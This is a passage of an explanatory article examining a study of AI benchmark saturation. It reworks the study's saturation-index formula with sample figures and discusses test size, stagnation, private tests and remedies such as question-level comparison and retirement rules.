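| SWAG | 2018 | 88% | 59.2% | 2018, within the margin of error (86.3%) | Its own training set |
| CommonsenseQA | 2018 | 88.9% | 55.9% | 2021 (89.4%) | Its own training set, with facts from ConceptNet |
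| HellaSwag | 2019 | 95.6% | 47.3% | 2023, within the margin of error (95.3%) | Its own training set and related web pages |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | 94.0% | 79.1% | 2022 (96.1%) | Its own training set |
| SimpleBench | 2024 | 83.7% | 41.7% | 2026 (86.6%) | None published |

The human baselines come from majority votes on every benchmark except the Winograd schemas and SimpleBench, so the baselines are not equivalent. The Winograd schemas lasted longest partly because the kind of language model that solved them did not exist until 2018.

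A test can also remain useful after a model passes the baseline. When ST-MoE passed it on WinoGrande in 2022, it scored 4.8 points higher than UNICORN, the previous record holder. Luck in the choice of questions could explain a gap of up to about 1.6 points, so the test still distinguished the two models.

### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the error expected in that gap. For a test with *n* questions, a best score of *s*₁ and a fifth-best score of *s*₅, the calculation has four steps:

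1. Effective number of questions: *N* = √*n*
2. Standard error of the gap: *E* = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *N*)
3. Normalised gap: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *E*
4. Saturation index: *S* = exp(−*R*²)

If the five systems score the same, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.37 when the gap equals one standard error and to 0.02 when the gap equals two standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

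Suppose the best score on HellaSwag's 10,042 validation items is 95.3% and the fifth best is 93.0%. The effective number of questions is about 100, so the standard error is √((0.045 + 0.065) / 100), or 3.3 points. The 2.3-point gap is 0.69 standard errors, which gives an index of 0.62.

The square root in the first step is a choice. The general formula is *N* = *n*^α, and Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5. The same two HellaSwag scores fall into very different classes under other settings:

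| α | Effective number of questions | Standard error | Index | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33 points | 0.995 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3.3 points | 0.62 | Moderate |
| 1 | 10,042 | 0.33 points | Practically 0 | Very low |

Standard statistics would use the full 10,042 questions, but Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to stop the size of a test from dominating the result. A larger error has some justification, because luck in the choice of questions is not the only source of noise. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag in OpenAI's test and 92.3% in Google's, a difference much closer to the 3.3-point error the square root gives than to the standard 0.33. But the square root isn't based on any estimate of that noise, and it reduces a test of 10,000 questions to a hundredth of its size but a test of 100 questions only to a tenth.

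The formula also understates how reliable the gap between the two systems is. It assumes that they answered different questions, but they answer the same ones and tend to miss the same ones.

### How the setting changes the count

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their choices of method affected the classification. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same class when they used the full number of questions. The share was 23.3% when they counted every test as a single question, and 48.3% when they compared the top three systems instead of the top five. They note that most benchmarks that changed class moved to a neighbouring one, and that the order of the benchmarks changed little, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92.

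A stable order supports the claim that one benchmark is more saturated than another. The figure of 29 is less certain, because it depends on where each benchmark falls relative to the 0.7 threshold. Using the full number of questions, *n*, raises the published index to the power √*n*. An index of 0.9 becomes 0.69 for a test of 12 questions and falls further for longer tests. The 15 benchmarks with indices between 0.7 and 0.9 would therefore all fall below 0.7 unless they had fewer than 12 questions. That would leave at most the 14 in the top class, and many of those would probably drop out too.

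Akhtar and colleagues describe five benchmarks in detail. The last column applies their formula with the full number of questions:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
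| LiveCodeBench (programming, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Practically 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Practically 0 |

The published indices probably overstate the noise. On TruthfulQA, the formula gives a standard error of 8.6 points, so a 6.7-point gap is less than one standard error. On Humanity's Last Exam, an 11.4-point gap is only 1.23 standard errors, below the 1.96 that researchers usually require to call a difference real. Akhtar and colleagues still describe that test as separating the top models well, which is reasonable given the scores but inconsistent with so large a standard error.

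### What the 60 benchmarks had in common

Akhtar and colleagues took most of their benchmarks from 61 technical reports and similar documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A benchmark from these documents had to appear in at least five of them. The researchers then recorded properties such as age, authorship and answer format, and compared the indices:

| Property | Groups | Result |
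|---|---|---|
| Access to the test | 4 private, 56 public | No detectable difference |
| Answer format | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | No meaningful difference |
| Language | 16 multilingual, 44 English only | Multilingual tests less often saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
| Authorship | 24 by experts, 18 by crowd workers, 18 mixed or synthetic | Expert-written tests less saturated than others of similar age |
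| Known faults | 40 with, 20 without | Faulty tests more often saturated, but 21 months older on average |

The result for private tests is weak evidence because it covers only four benchmarks. If we drew four of the 60 benchmarks at random, there would be about a 6% chance of getting none of the 29 saturated ones, so luck could have explained the result even if no private test had been saturated. The conference version of the paper counts eight private benchmarks, which is still a small group.

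Keeping test answers secret does not always prevent saturation. The official test answers for WinoGrande and HellaSwag were never public, but models reached the human baseline on both. Hiding the answers prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on related data, and it can also get better at the task.

Expert authorship looks more promising, but experts often write about harder subjects, and that difficulty may be what separates the models' scores. Expert authorship also doesn't always prevent saturation. Experts wrote Math-500, which has an index of 0.92, and GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. The top five GPQA Diamond scores in the study ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index above 0.8 by the study's formula. SWAG, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA all relied on crowd workers, so they provide no evidence on whether expert-written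 versions would have lasted longer.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with a saturation index of at least 0.7 was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. Neither trend was statistically significant, and with 60 benchmarks in three age groups, the difference in shares is only two or three benchmarks.

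Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the properties together, in which age and test size had the most consistent effects. The model explained 88% of the variation in the index. But one version of it has 20 coefficients for 60 benchmarks, and a model that flexible can fit its own data well without predicting anything about new benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that the top systems' scores converge because researchers repeatedly try to raise scores on a fixed test, but they note that they could not identify the cause from their data.

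Popularity had no clear effect of its own. After the researchers controlled for age, the correlation between a benchmark's citations and its saturation index was 0.22, which could be due to chance. They mostly chose benchmarks that developers already used widely, so the comparison is weak evidence about obscure ones.

HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA are among the 60 benchmarks, but the paper shows their individual indices only in a chart. EvalEval's *Benchmark Saturation*, the study's public code and data, includes the leaderboard records needed to recalculate such values.

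A commonsense test's saturation index can depend heavily on which systems the leaderboard includes. On WinoGrande, ST-MoE scored 96.1%, UNICORN 91.3%, CompassMTL 90.5%, UnifiedQA 89.4% and Claude 3 Opus 88.5%. If these are taken as the top five scores on the 1,767 test problems, the index is 0.18, which counts as low. But part of the spread reflects different methods, because four of the systems had trained on WinoGrande and Claude 3 Opus had not been fine-tuned for it. Among general-purpose models without fine-tuning, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were only one point apart. A leaderboard that developers have stopped updating can also show a wide gap between old systems long after newer ones have closed it.

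### Test size and stagnation

Larger tests had lower indices, and Akhtar and colleagues treat size as one of the main influences on saturation. Part of this link comes from the formula, which divides the gap between scores by an error that shrinks as the test grows, so larger tests can detect smaller differences. The same top scores, 95.3% and 93.0%, give an index of 0.90 on a test with 500 questions, 0.82 with 1,767 and 0.62 with 10,042. To learn whether size has any further effect, researchers would have to compare the gaps without dividing them by this error.

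The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the best systems are just as close together but score well below the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index of the five detailed cases, yet its top systems score only about 79%, which the authors call stagnation. The formula gives stagnated tests a higher index. A 2.3-point gap on 10,042 questions gives an index of 0.62 when the best score is 95.3%, but 0.90 when it is 52.3%, because the standard error is largest for scores near 50%.

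Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated only if scores are near the ceiling, but they estimate the ceiling as the best observed score. The best system is always at that ceiling, so this requirement excludes nothing. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated rather than saturated. Distinguishing the two would take an independent estimate of the ceiling, such as one based on a check of the answer key.

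Benchmark records that stagnate often start rising again. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves of record scores, from language and vision benchmarks, into three groups by shape. In 460 cases the record rose fairly steadily, in 378 it rose early and then levelled off, and in 241 it stayed nearly flat before a late jump. They give three possible reasons for a plateau: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or the scores have reached the ceiling. Readers cannot tell which reason applies from the shape of the curve alone.

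Scores on the Winograd schemas jumped late, rising sharply only after 2018. Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as another example of how a new kind of model can end a period of stagnant scores.

### Remedies

Akhtar and colleagues recommend updating benchmarks regularly, reporting uncertainty, setting rules in advance for revising or retiring a benchmark, and using tests that can detect smaller differences.

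To tell apart two systems that score near 95% and differ by one point, a test needs about 3,600 questions. Halving that gap quadruples the number needed, to about 14,600. Experts write too slowly to supply that many, so test makers usually turn to crowd workers or language models, even though having experts write the questions seemed to help.

Adding more questions of the same quality also doesn't fix errors in the answer key. If those errors limit HellaSwag scores to about 95%, doubling the number of questions wouldn't raise that limit. Akhtar and colleagues also suggest using harder questions and scoring different skills separately. Separate scores could reveal differences that don't show in an average, but each score would be less certain because it would be based on fewer questions.

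An easier way to gain precision is to compare systems question by question. Suppose one system scores 95.3% and another 93.0%, and the first misses only questions that the second also misses. They then differ on 2.3% of the questions, and the standard error of the gap on 10,042 questions falls from 0.33 to 0.15 points. This comparison requires developers to publish their models' individual answers, or at least which ones were right.

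New questions make it harder for models to benefit from memorised answers, but LiveBench and LiveCodeBench have saturation indices of 0.99 and 0.77 despite regular updates. New questions of the same difficulty will not separate models with similar abilities. HellaSwag lasted longer than SWAG because it used a different model to write the wrong endings, which made the questions harder as well as new.

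There is little evidence that refreshing a benchmark keeps it from saturating. Akhtar and colleagues name Dynabench, a platform where people keep writing questions that current models get wrong, as a design that resists saturation, but it is not among the 60 benchmarks they measured. Updates also make it hard to compare scores from different years, and allowing such comparisons was one of the main reasons for using a shared benchmark. Test makers can reduce this problem by running some of the same systems on both the old and new versions.

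Publishing a margin of error with each score takes almost no effort, and it would stop readers from treating a half-point lead as progress. But the usual margin accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, and that chance cannot explain the difference between GPT-4's two HellaSwag scores.

Readers also need to know how a developer ran the test. EvalEval, the research coalition behind the saturation study, tracks this information for more than 130,000 published scores. Its paper *A reporting layer* finds that 78% of results omit at least one relevant detail of the set-up, most often the limit on answer length or the method for selecting the model's words. Scores diverged between set-ups in 475 of the 2,761 cases where the records allowed a comparison.

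A rule for retiring benchmarks, set in advance, would stop developers from promoting scores on a test that no longer separates their models. The rule should not depend on the index alone, because a test on which scores have stagnated may become useful again. If organisers had dropped the Winograd schemas in 2016 because no program stood out, they would have missed the rise in scores that began two years later.

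A saturation rule also has to specify which models it covers. HellaSwag can no longer rank the leading models reliably, but the five best of the eight small models in the 2025 audit scored between 59% and 69%. Those scores give an index of 0.11, so the test still separates small models well, though this doesn't establish what it measures.

Some researchers would keep saturated tests and use them to measure something else. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* does this with CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research. After accuracy levelled off, the paper corrected faulty tasks, added unfamiliar kinds of tasks, and compared the agents on reliability and efficiency. Stricter scoring can also reveal differences that single attempts hide. Humanity's First Exam, for example, requires a model to succeed consistently on all four versions of a task.

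Another approach combines many benchmarks. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index uses a model's scores on different tests to estimate its general capability as a single number. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates this capability to the expected score. Because the index includes both easy tests that help place weak models and hard tests that help place strong ones, the scale can continue after any one test saturates. The index cannot replace a commonsense benchmark, because that number does not show how much of a model's score comes from common sense.
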